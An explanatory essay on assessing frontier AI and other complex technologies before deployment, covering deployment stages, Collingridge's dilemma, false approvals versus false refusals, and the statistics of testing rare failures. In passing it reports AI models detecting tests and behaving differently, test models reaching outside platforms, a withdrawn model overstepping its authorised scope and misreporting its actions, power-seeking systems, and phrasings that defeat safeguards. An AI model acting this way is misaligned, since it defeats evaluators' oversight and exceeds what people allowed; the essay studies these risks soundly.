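# Assessing complex technologies before deployment, and the costs of withholding them

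## What does it mean to assess a technology before deployment?

Pre-deployment assessment is the study of a technology before it enters use, to find out what it can do, how it fails and what effects its use would have. New medicines, aircraft and cars all go through some version of it. In recent years the idea has become central to debates about frontier AI models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The proposal is to assess the technology first, deploy it if the result is acceptable, and otherwise hold it back. A developer who lacks the evidence to show acceptable safety would therefore have to wait.

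One objection is that nobody can assess a very complex technology well in advance, because its effects depend on who adopts it, what they combine it with and how everyone else adapts. None of this has happened yet when the technology is tested in a laboratory, so a pass certifies less than it appears to. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a further difficulty with AI, which is that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release.

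The other objection is that waiting can do harm. People who would have benefited from the technology go without it. A less careful competitor may deploy something similar anyway, in which case the careful developer has lost ground without preventing the danger. Some technologies also protect against other dangers. For example, a model that finds software flaws can help defenders fix them, but only once the defenders have it.

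These objections are connected. If assessment finds nothing, people go without the technology's benefits during the wait and gain nothing in return, but if it finds most serious dangers, the wait may be worthwhile even when those losses are large. Bengio and colleagues describe governments as facing an "evidence dilemma" over AI, in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

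### From training to open weights

Deployment means making a technology available for use outside its developer's tests. The two main ways to deploy an AI model are hosted access, where the model runs on computers the developer controls and customers use it over the internet, and publishing the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) for anyone to download. Internal use is a developer's use of its own model for real work, before or without any outside release. Withholding means not deploying a technology that is ready to deploy, whether temporarily or permanently.

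Definitions of deployment vary. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, defines it as the point where a system moves from the testing environment to a position of real-world influence, and notes that this is often gradual. Much internal use would count under his definition. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, reviews definitions of the term and finds that most could extend beyond public or commercial release, and that some explicitly include internal use. The definition matters because a company can truthfully say that it is withholding a model from the public while its own engineers use that model every day.

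Training begins with pre-training, which Bengio and colleagues say takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Further training then refines the model for particular kinds of work. The developer can stop at any point, delete the weights or start again, though doing so loses time and money. There is no finished model to withhold at this stage, so the nearest equivalent is to pause training. But a half-finished model can already do harm if it has tools and a connection to the outside world. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic had both reported incidents in which test versions of their models reached third-party platforms online. Carlsmith uses the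 term "unintentional deployment" for a system that breaks out of its training environment and gains real influence without anyone having decided to grant it, and withholding the model afterwards does not reverse that.

Internal use tends to come next, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* predicts that the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that build them. A company can switch off such a model quickly, but it cannot as easily take back the code the model wrote or the research it sped up. For this reason, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) places internal use upstream of release, since how a developer uses its best system affects which systems exist later and how soon. Withholding a model at this stage would mean denying it to the developer's own staff, a much stronger measure than keeping it from the public. The same paper finds that current rules can miss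 internal use entirely because the line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" is unclear.

Testing overlaps with all of this. Developers typically alternate between further training and tests until the results meet their specifications, so there may be no single point at which a finished model is tested. Almost everything remains reversible while the model stays on controlled machines. Withholding at this stage, in its plainest sense, means that the developer has a working model and doesn't release it. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026. Bloomberg reported that the model fell short of what the company wanted in staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done. OpenAI scrapped that model permanently, but released a more capable one, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, less than two months later. A useful question in any case of withholding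 is therefore whether the developer is holding back a particular model or a level of capability.

With limited access, the developer first releases the model to a small group of outsiders and withholds it from everyone else. OpenAI opened GPT-6 Astra this way in September 2026, and *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) described the release as phased. The developer knows who the users are, can watch what they do and can revoke their access. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) adds that, on a hosted system with few users, the developer can update or shut down every copy with little disruption.

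General hosted release extends access to anyone who signs up or pays. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced this kind of release for GPT-6.2 Astra, through OpenAI's consumer products and an interface for programmers. The developer can still withdraw the model, but doing so now disrupts people who have built work around it. Even after a withdrawal, users keep the model's outputs, and other developers can train cheaper models on them. Bengio and colleagues note that this technique, called distillation, can spread advanced capabilities even when the original weights stay private.

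Releasing a model's weights ends the developer's control over it. Anyone can copy the files, modify the model and try to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall every copy. A developer that regrets the release can withhold only the next model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. The harm from a mistaken assessment grows as access widens, most sharply at the final step to full openness. Evidence good enough for a trial with fifty known customers may therefore be far too weak for a permanent public release.

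### Testing, risk estimates and forecasts

People use the word "assessment" for at least three activities, and some of the disagreement over whether assessment is feasible probably comes from confusing them. The first is testing the artefact, which yields a measurement. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) describes how the US road-safety regulator does this by putting dummies in cars and running them into walls. The second is estimating the risk of a given use, such as how many people will die in that model of car each year. That number also depends on drivers, roads and speed limits. The third is forecasting effects on society, such as what mass car ownership does to cities, shops and the air, and more crash tests will not help with that.

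In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published a capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do. The institute built a simulated company network with serious defences and asked models to take administrative control of the network's research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

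The test alone is not enough to estimate how much risk the public release of such a model would create. AISI acknowledged that the models ran with their safeguards disabled, that no human security team was watching the network, and that a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than the designers had intended. These conditions suggest that the result overstates the danger to a well-defended company. But AISI also pointed out that a bigger budget or a human steering the model could have improved the attack. A risk estimate has to specify who would have the model, with which safeguards, against which targets, and how fast the defenders would react. The same test result can therefore support two quite different estimates. Customers of a hosted model face its safeguards, but someone who downloads open weights may remove them, so a test with the safeguards off is more realistic for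 open weights.

The effects on society are even less direct. Cheap automated attacks might push companies to rebuild their networks or move them to a few large providers, and defenders might gain more than attackers from the same models. The organised study of such effects to inform public decisions is known as technology assessment. Bengio and colleagues class risks to the labour market and human autonomy as "systemic", and a simulated network provides no evidence about either.

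The three activities differ greatly in difficulty. An evaluator can repeat a test of the artefact and have an answer within days. Risk estimates rest on assumptions about people, some of them hostile, although evaluators can later use incident records to correct those assumptions. A forecast about society may be impossible to check until society has already changed. Test results are also an uncertain guide to performance in use. Bengio and colleagues report an "evaluation gap", in which AI systems often perform impressively in controlled tests but worse in real conditions. People who disagree about whether frontier models "can be assessed" may therefore both be right, because they may be talking about different activities.

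### False approval and false refusal

A developer deciding whether to deploy a technology can make two kinds of mistake. It can deploy something it should have held back, which is a false approval, or withhold something it should have deployed, which is a false refusal.

| | Unacceptably dangerous in fact | Acceptably safe in fact |
|---|---|---|
| **Deploy (eat the rice)** | False approval: food poisoning | Correct approval: lunch |
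| **Withhold (throw it away)** | Correct refusal: no illness | False refusal: good food in the bin |

The columns refer to the facts, not the evidence at hand, so a careful decision can still be a false approval or a false refusal. If the person is stricter about smell, they will make fewer false approvals but more false refusals. To reduce both, they need better information, such as a date on the lid.

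The two errors also differ in how visible their harms are. A false approval produces an event with victims, a cause and often a financial cost. Carlsmith cites an estimate of about $20 billion in direct costs for the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, with tens of billions more in cancelled orders. A false refusal usually produces no such event. Carlsmith remarks in passing that self-driving cars may turn out too safe by the time they are common, because they could have replaced more dangerous human drivers earlier. If so, the people who die in the meantime die in ordinary crashes, which are attributed to causes such as a tired driver rather than to the delay. Refusal also prevents the use that would have shown it to be mistaken, which makes the error harder to correct.

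This asymmetry has limits. A developer notices a false refusal quickly, in lost sales, even if the public does not. Some false approvals also stay hidden, since a criminal who used a model to write an attack has no reason to say so. It matters who does the assessment, because officials, who take the blame for visible disasters, probably lean towards refusal, while companies probably lean towards approval.

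### Who assesses, and what the deciders weigh

Developers assess their own models and publish the results in system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for instance, has separate parts on internal deployment, capabilities, safeguards and threat modelling. In the US, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small division of the Commerce Department, evaluates models under voluntary agreements with developers, though Associated Press reported in November 2026 that it had stopped publishing its research. The UK's AISI does similar work before models are released, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) stress in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to compel access. Independent evaluators, such as the British firm Apollo Research, also assess models, but according to Associated Press the big developers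 can limit these evaluators' access or do without them.

How decision-makers use an assessment depends on much besides its findings. Carlsmith lists reasons why they might deploy an AI system that will, in fact, seek power in ways its designers did not intend. That danger is narrower than those most assessments look for, but his list applies well to others.

Part of the list concerns what decision-makers believe. They may not know that the system is dangerous, and their chance of finding out depends on how hard they look for evidence, how powerful their tests are, how closely the tests resemble real use, whether the system deceives them, their past experience with such problems, and how well they reason in general. The rest concerns what they stand to gain or lose. Their reasons to deploy are profit, power, prestige, the excitement of discovery, and the hope of curing diseases or solving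 other social problems. They may also need to keep up with a competitor or want to stop someone else from deploying first. Their reasons not to deploy are the poor sales of an unreliable product, legal consequences, damage to their reputation, fear for themselves and their families, and concern for everybody else.

Carlsmith combines these in a diagram that amounts to a calculation of expected value. Let *p* be the decision-makers' probability that the system is safe, let *B* and *C* be the benefits and costs of deploying it, and let the subscripts *s* and *d* stand for the cases where it is safe and where it is dangerous. Then

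V(deploy) = *p*(*B*ₛ − *C*ₛ) + (1 − *p*)(*B*_d − *C*_d),

and the decision-makers compare this with the value of the alternatives, such as running more tests, retraining the system or scrapping it. He calls this a toy model, and real boards need not reason so explicitly. It does show where testing enters, which is mainly through *p*. A test that could not move *p* far enough to change the decision would be worth nothing to the people deciding, however long they waited for it.

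Whether deployment seems worthwhile can depend heavily on whose losses are counted. Suppose, for illustration, that deployment brings a benefit of 10 whether or not the system is safe, that a dangerous system does harm of 100, and that scrapping the system is worth zero. Deployment then beats scrapping only if *p*, the probability that the system is safe, is above 0.9. If only 20 of the 100 falls on the developer, through lawsuits and lost reputation, the developer's own threshold drops to 0.5, and it would deploy a system that it thought 40% likely to be dangerous. Carlsmith makes the same point without numbers, by comparison with carbon emissions, whose harm to society falls mostly on others rather than the emitters. Developers also rarely capture all the benefits that their users get, so a developer that counts only its own share may withhold something that society would want.

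He worries about systems that perform very well in testing. He does not expect companies to deploy systems that fail obviously, because those are of no use to anyone. But good behaviour in tests does not guarantee good behaviour on every later input, and a system that has proved useful is hard to withhold. He thinks at least some actors would use such a system during a pandemic, or while a rival country was gaining ground, even if they strongly suspected it was dangerous.

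## Can the effects of a complex technology be foreseen?

The best-known argument that the effects of a complex technology cannot be foreseen comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that a technology is easiest to change when it is new, but that nobody then knows enough about its harmful effects to justify changing it. People learn the effects by living with the technology, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). In 1900, for example, a government could have restricted cars with little disruption but had no obvious reason to. By 1960 the reasons were clearer, but millions of people lived in suburbs that depended on the car.

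A technology's effects are hard to foresee early in its development, and by the time they are clear, the technology is often difficult and expensive to change. Scholars now call this Collingridge's dilemma. One response is to learn more about the effects at the start, but Collingridge put more faith in making late changes easier and less expensive.

### Keeping mistakes cheap

Collingridge thought that people would always make mistakes about technology, a view he took from the philosopher Karl Popper. He concluded that they should prefer technologies whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct cheaply. He used the term "control cost" for the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision. Ten small power stations have a lower control cost than one huge one, because the owner can close two of them and keep the rest. Keeping alternatives available also helps, so that nobody depends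 on a single technology. However, large, specialised plant is often cheaper to run, provided that the decision to build it was right. Collingridge treated long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure as signs that a technology would be hard to correct. He studied these signs in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle.

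Frontier AI is a mixed case by these tests. A developer can replace a hosted model quickly, so one bad release may be easy to correct. But the data centres and chip factories behind the models show all of Collingridge's warning signs, and there is no remedy once a model's weights have been published.

Collingridge also described a trap for forecasters, which he called the "hedging circle". Electricity planners assume generous growth in demand, just in case, and build large power stations to meet it. Customers respond to the plentiful supply by using more, so the forecast comes true. This doesn't show that the planners could foresee demand, because the power stations they built helped to increase it.

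Genus and Stirling admire Collingridge and think that many people who cite his dilemma neglect the rest of his work, but they find gaps in that work. He wanted the people affected by a technology to share power over it, but he never explained how to identify them beforehand or how they would prevail against large companies and governments. His preference for small steps also fits badly with problems such as climate change, which may call for large and rapid ones. Genus and Stirling suggest that many small steps can add up to a transformation, but concede that the tension remains. This tension matters for any technology that protects people from another danger, because going slowly leaves them exposed to that danger for longer.

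A reversible decision can also have irreversible effects. A government can ban a refrigerant gas within a year or two, but the gas already in the atmosphere may stay there for decades.

### Organised forecasting

Others have tried to learn more at the start. The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise its members on the likely effects of new technologies. The office produced about 750 reports, on subjects such as acid rain, lie detectors and missile defence. The reports typically set out policy options with the consequences of each, and left the choice to Congress. In 1995 a new Republican majority, which had promised to cut spending, withdrew the office's funding. Some critics complained that its reports took too long or repeated work done elsewhere, and others thought it biased. Congress did not base its decision on an audit of the office's forecasts, which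 would have been difficult because a list of options with conditional consequences is hard to mark right or wrong.

Brey (2012), in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, argues that uncertainty is a major problem for the ethics of new technology, and that only methodologically sound forecasting and futures studies can overcome it. It is unclear how much uncertainty sound methods can remove. Andrews, in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, points out that decades of investment in data and models have produced good forecasts of tomorrow's weather, but not of next month's, and that forecasts of tomorrow's share prices are often badly wrong. Share prices depend on what people do, and some of those people react to the forecasts. The social effects of a technology are probably more like share prices than weather in this respect.

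For such cases, Andrews distinguishes prediction, which picks out the one most likely future, from foresight, which prepares people for several plausible ones. He also separates unintended effects from unanticipated ones. A doctor who prescribes a painkiller does not intend the drowsiness it causes, but expects it and tells the patient not to drive. The purpose of foresight is to turn surprises into known side effects like this one.

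Andrews groups the methods into drawing analogies with older technologies, studying closely how people work with the existing technology, and projecting from models of whole systems. To show why close study matters, he cites a computer system for entering doctors' orders. It was meant to reduce medical errors, but patient deaths rose significantly after its introduction because it did not perform as expected in real conditions.

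### Deployment as an experiment on society

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, van de Poel (2015) argues that regulators should not judge a technology by predicting its social consequences, as they often do, because this approach cannot deal with the unknowns in social change. He proposes treating the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society, in which the people who live with the technology are subjects, whether or not anyone has asked for their consent. Regulators would then decide whether it is acceptable to run the experiment, which they can do even when nobody knows how it will end.

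Van de Poel derives his conditions from four principles that medicine already has for experiments on people. To avoid harm, those in charge should contain the risks, scale up gradually, monitor the results, and be able and willing to stop. To do good, they should have a reasonable expectation of social benefit. To respect autonomy, they should inform the subjects, let them withdraw, and get approval from a democratically legitimate body. To be just, they should distribute hazards and benefits fairly and give vulnerable people extra protection.

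Under this approach, a pre-deployment assessment only has to establish that the first step is small enough to survive and that somebody will notice if it goes wrong. It no longer has to establish what the technology will do to society. A limited release of an AI model to known customers meets several of the conditions, but others are much harder to meet. For example, someone whose bank is attacked with the help of an AI model never joined the experiment and cannot leave it. Gradual scaling also reveals only effects that appear at small scale, so a social network with a thousand members shows very little about how it would affect a national election.

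### When users choose the purpose

When a technology has one purpose, assessors can start with its intended use. A company that wants to sell a blood-pressure drug names the disease, the dose and the patients, so the regulator can look for harm in similar patients. With a general-purpose technology, users choose the uses after release. The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, notes that people can in principle use general-purpose AI systems for anything, but in practice will use them only in ways they can imagine. Assessors have the same limit, and a few dozen of them will not think of every use that several hundred million users will.

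A technology's effects are harder to foresee when it can be combined with others. Suppose users can connect a model to any of 100 other online services. An assessor could perhaps examine all 100 connections, but the model could also link 4,950 pairs of services and more than 160,000 sets of three.

General-purpose software can also spread quickly, which shortens the time between learning about an effect and being stuck with it. Lazar argues that a new AI model can reach billions of people through a software update, because the companies that fund the research also own the products that everyone uses. He recalls that by 2010 a research advance in predicting clicks could reach 700 million Facebook users within months. He also cites an opposing view from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who hold that frontier research usually takes time to turn into working products, which would leave more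 time to observe effects and correct them. Lazar expects adoption to be slow in some fields and almost overnight in others.

### Late lessons and false alarms

Past cases provide some evidence of how well people have judged technologies early. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* describes fourteen hazards on which authorities acted late. It dates the first reports of radiation injuries to 1896, the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898, and a similar warning about CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer, to 1974. Inaction on asbestos contributed to hundreds of thousands of deaths from the cancer mesothelioma. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the agency asked its authors to judge decisions by the spirit of the times rather than with hindsight.

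These histories show that people can recognise a hazard long before they act on it. They are weaker evidence for assessment before deployment, because the warnings came after use had begun. Doctors were already using X-rays in 1896, factories were already working with asbestos in 1898, and by 1974 CFCs had been in refrigerators for about forty years. The agency's explanation for the slow response is that prevention usually has tangible, immediate costs that fall on identifiable people, whereas the costs of doing nothing tend to come later and spread more widely.

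All of those cases are false approvals. The agency also asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none that it considered suitable. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the agency's later volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false alarms and checked each against reviews by international bodies or, failing that, national agencies and scientific journals. They counted a false alarm as genuine only if a regulator had taken measures against a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", which they put at 67% or more, that the risk was absent.

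| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Asbestos in schools |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulator acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could raise another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The four genuine false alarms were the required US cancer warning on saccharin, the restrictions on food irradiation, the American vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976, and a decision in 1971 to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed hazards, and that fear of them is no reason to avoid warranted precaution.

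Their count is too weak to support that conclusion. It depends heavily on the unsettled cases, which include genetically modified crops. Regulators can restrict a product for decades without anyone proving it safe, and under this definition the restriction never counts as a false alarm. If all 32 unsettled cases turned out to be harmless and over-regulated, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36. The "real" risks are also open to dispute. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) had reported the same four cases in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that they called many highly uncertain risks real, for instance by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as causes. Hansen and Tickner accept that such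 judgements are partly subjective, and say they published their categories so that others could repeat the exercise.

How the cases were found matters even more. Most of the 88 came from a few works whose authors thought regulation was excessive. These works would probably not mention a product that a company quietly dropped, or never developed because it feared the regulator. So 4 out of 88 is the share of published complaints that held up when checked, and the share of all precautions that were mistaken could be much higher or lower.

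Only food irradiation clearly resembles a false refusal. The swine flu vaccination campaign was closer to the opposite. Officials feared an epidemic, which never came, and hurried to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine by the time officials suspended the campaign. Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, appeared in roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, against fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. A trial with a few thousand volunteers would almost certainly have missed a difference that small.

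### What people have foreseen and what they have missed

People can sometimes foresee the effects of a complex technology. Lazar's example is algorithmic discrimination. Researchers warned early that careless use of machine learning in decisions about people would disadvantage minorities. They demonstrated the biases, proposed ways to reduce them, and argued against deploying systems that could not be fixed. The harm so far has been smaller than a reader of that literature might have feared, and Lazar credits the warnings. He doesn't estimate what would have happened without them, so it is unclear how much they helped. But he points out that foresight is hard to judge because a warning people act on can look afterwards like a false alarm.

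Forecasts of this sort are relatively easy because they need few assumptions about society. If a model is good at finding software flaws, it is easy to foresee that criminals will use it to break into computers, because both the capability and the motive are known. A developer can also test for the capability before release.

Predictions about mass behaviour have been less accurate. From 2001 onwards, prominent writers warned that the internet and recommendation algorithms would trap people in "filter bubbles" of agreeable opinion, but Lazar reports that the reality has been much more complicated. Others expected targeted advertising to give companies control over what people do, but research found its effects modest at best. When language models became capable, some commentators predicted that synthetic content would destroy democratic institutions by itself. Lazar thinks these forecasters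 all worked out what a technology could do and wrongly assumed that society would let it happen, without considering how people adapt, lose interest or find other uses.

Interactions between systems are hard to foresee for a similar reason. The computer system for doctors' orders may have looked sound on its own, but problems arose from how it interacted with hospitals' working habits.

This pattern is plausible but rests on a few examples chosen to make a point. A proper test would follow up every warning made about new technologies in, say, 1990, and also count the harms that nobody had warned about. *Late lessons* has only warnings that proved right, and Hansen and Tickner's list has only those that somebody called wrong, so even together they cannot show how reliable early warnings are.

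### Why anticipation is unavoidable

Lazar argues that assessors should forecast social effects rather than wait for evidence, because some technologies may do serious harm before anyone can develop a remedy. In those cases, he argues, the only protection is to design against the harm in advance, which requires some expectation of what it will be. He thinks the case for forecasting is strongest when progress is fast, the gap between research and wide deployment is short, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and someone can influence them early.

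A developer that releases a technology without forecasting its effects assumes that any harm will be small or slow enough to correct, and one that withholds it assumes that the harm would be large and too fast to correct. The alternatives to forecasting also require some forecasting. Collingridge's advice to choose technologies that are easy to correct requires a guess about how people will come to rely on them, and the monitoring van de Poel proposes requires some idea of what to look for.

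Lazar proposes forecasting less ambitiously. He limits forecasts to a "technological horizon", the range of possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from present technology and institutions. Within it, analysts ask which features of a system would make particular harms or benefits more likely, without trying to predict the overall outcome. For example, a few platform companies are already powerful, so AI agents that carry out long tasks for their users may well concentrate power further. A designer or regulator can act on that knowledge without having to predict everything about society in 2040.

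The method is less reliable for AI that would transform every part of society at once, because the analysis could then treat little as fixed. Lazar thinks that even these effects can probably be foreseen, since such systems would resemble current ones and come from the same companies, but he acknowledges that experts disagree.

Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, look for early warnings that would give people more time to act. They ask experts which milestones would lead to a worrying event, such as language models corrupting political debate, and the experts draw a diagram of how the milestones depend on one another. A milestone that many others depend on becomes a "canary", after the birds that warned miners of bad air. Cremer and Whittlestone prefer this to asking when the event will happen, because experts disagree widely about dates and a survey does not reveal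 why. They also ask specialists only about their own field, so a machine-learning researcher, for instance, would describe the limits of the methods he or she uses every day.

The method is presented as a prototype, with two illustrations and no record of successful warnings. It is better suited to tracking capabilities than to predicting how the public will react to them. It could therefore help a government decide when to begin an assessment, but would be less help in deciding what to conclude.

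## How much can testing prove?

The simplest way to show that a model rarely gives a dangerous answer is to send it many requests, check every answer and count the failures. Even if there are none, the true failure rate may be above zero, because a small test can easily miss a rare failure. A short calculation gives the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with a test that finds no failures.

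### The rule of three

Let *p* be the probability of a failure on each trial, and suppose that the trials are independent, so that one result has no bearing on the next. One trial then passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* trials all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a given value of *p* would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time, a tester who sees a clean run can reject that value with 95% confidence. The highest value that survives is the solution of

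(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a technology passes *n* trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, for example, the bound is one in 100. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

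To show that a frontier AI model fails less than once in 100 million requests, a developer would need about 300 million trials without a failure. A model that failed once in 100 million requests would still fail about ten times a day if it served a billion requests daily. Jones, Tong and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions every day.

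The same arithmetic gives a test's detection power, the probability that it finds a danger that exists. A million random requests have only about a 1% chance of exposing a failure that occurs once in 100 million. A developer could perhaps afford to run hundreds of millions of short requests, but long tasks cost far more. GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on the UK institute's simulated network had a median cost of $168 a run, and 300 million runs at that price would cost about $50 billion.

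### Cars and flight software

The difficulty of proving safety through testing was familiar to engineers long before language models. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The benchmark was the death rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

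That is the best case. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test of 5 billion miles would have only an even chance of showing it. An 80% chance would require 11 billion miles, which would take the fleet more than 500 years. Less serious events are much easier to measure because they are more common. Driving 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate, and the same fleet could do that in two months. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot establish safety, and recommend pilot schemes and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

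Flight-control software has to meet a much stricter standard. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would run for about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, on average before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

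Their 1993 paper also examines two shortcuts. The first is to fix each bug as it appears and project the improvement forward. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend had continued, the programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation standard, and finding the 23rd alone would have required running the program for about 340,000 years.

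The other shortcut is redundancy. Separate teams write three versions of the program, and the system uses the majority's answer. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when the researchers Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. Testers also can't easily confirm that the versions of a given system are independent, because observing joint failures at the required rate would take just as long as observing failures of a single, very reliable program.

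Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system handles only one input a month, and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls to 16 days. So the difficulty of testing depends on both how often people will use a system and how reliable it has to be. An AI model that a laboratory uses twice a year needs far less testing than the same model on everybody's phone.

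According to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), an observer who has watched a program run for 1,000 hours without failing, and knows nothing else about it, should give it about an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To give it an even chance of lasting a billion hours, the observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing. Any greater confidence requires strong evidence from outside the test.

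Complex systems can still be reliable. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. However, the telephone company learned how reliable its switches were by running a great many of them. Littlewood and Strigini think that engineers might make a new system extremely reliable but have no way of knowing it until the system had been used a great deal.

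In their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note that faster computers allow much longer simulated tests. The main doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program marks the answers correctly. They also say they did not set a fixed numerical limit on what engineers can show, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Marking is a serious problem for language models. No team of people could read 300 million answers, so another model would have to mark most of them, and if that model never recognised a certain kind of dangerous answer, extra trials would not reveal it.

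### Why AI models are harder to test

The rule of three assumes that test requests are a random sample of the requests a model will receive in use. A program's reliability depends on its setting, so the same operating system can fail much more often at one site than at another. A general-purpose model's setting keeps changing as users find new uses for it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the existing frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature and says that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

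Attackers make the assumption even less realistic. Suppose an odd phrasing defeats a model's safeguards, and ordinary users would hit on it once in 100 million requests. An attacker who discovers the phrasing can use it every time and post it online for others. The failure rate for those people is close to 100%, even though the developer's estimate for ordinary users was correct.

Testers can search for failures as attackers do, instead of sampling at random. This usually finds more failures, but a search that finds none is harder to interpret, because the model may be safe or attackers may be more inventive than the testers were. Jones and colleagues warn that a search can find behaviour too rare to matter in practice, and can also miss serious failures by looking in the wrong place.

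Engineers can also gain confidence in a physical structure by testing it with a heavier load than it will ever carry, since a bridge that holds 100 tonnes will almost certainly hold 50. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this reasoning does not apply to software, which fails on particular combinations of events rather than when a measurable stress becomes too great. A language model can likewise refuse a request in one wording and comply in another, and there is no obvious test so demanding that passing it would imply passing the rest.

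Each update also weakens the old evidence. A change that repairs one fault may introduce another, possibly worse one. To be as confident as before, the developer would have to run the revised model for a long time. Yet OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months after scrapping its predecessor. Some evidence surely carries over between similar models, but nobody has a good measure of how much. If a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently, even a perfect sample of requests will give misleading results.

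### Forecasting rare failures

So far each trial has counted only as a pass or a fail, which discards useful information. A model that refuses a dangerous request may have been very close to answering it. Jones and colleagues measure how close, and use the result to estimate how the model will behave when it receives many more requests.

1. Choose a behaviour, such as giving instructions for making chlorine gas, and collect a sample of requests that might produce it.
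2. For each request, estimate the probability that the model's answer shows the behaviour. The tester can sample many answers to the same request or, more cheaply, calculate the probability the model assigns to one specific harmful answer.
3. Convert each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, suggests that these points will often lie close to a straight line.
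5. Extend the line to the size of the deployment and convert the score back into a probability.

Suppose the riskiest request in 100 produces the behaviour about six times in a million attempts, and the riskiest in 1,000 about once in 8,000. If the straight line continued, the riskiest in 10,000 would produce it about once in 850 attempts, and the riskiest in 100,000 about once in 160. The developer might have seen no failures in an ordinary test of 1,000 requests, but would now have reason to expect some after deployment.

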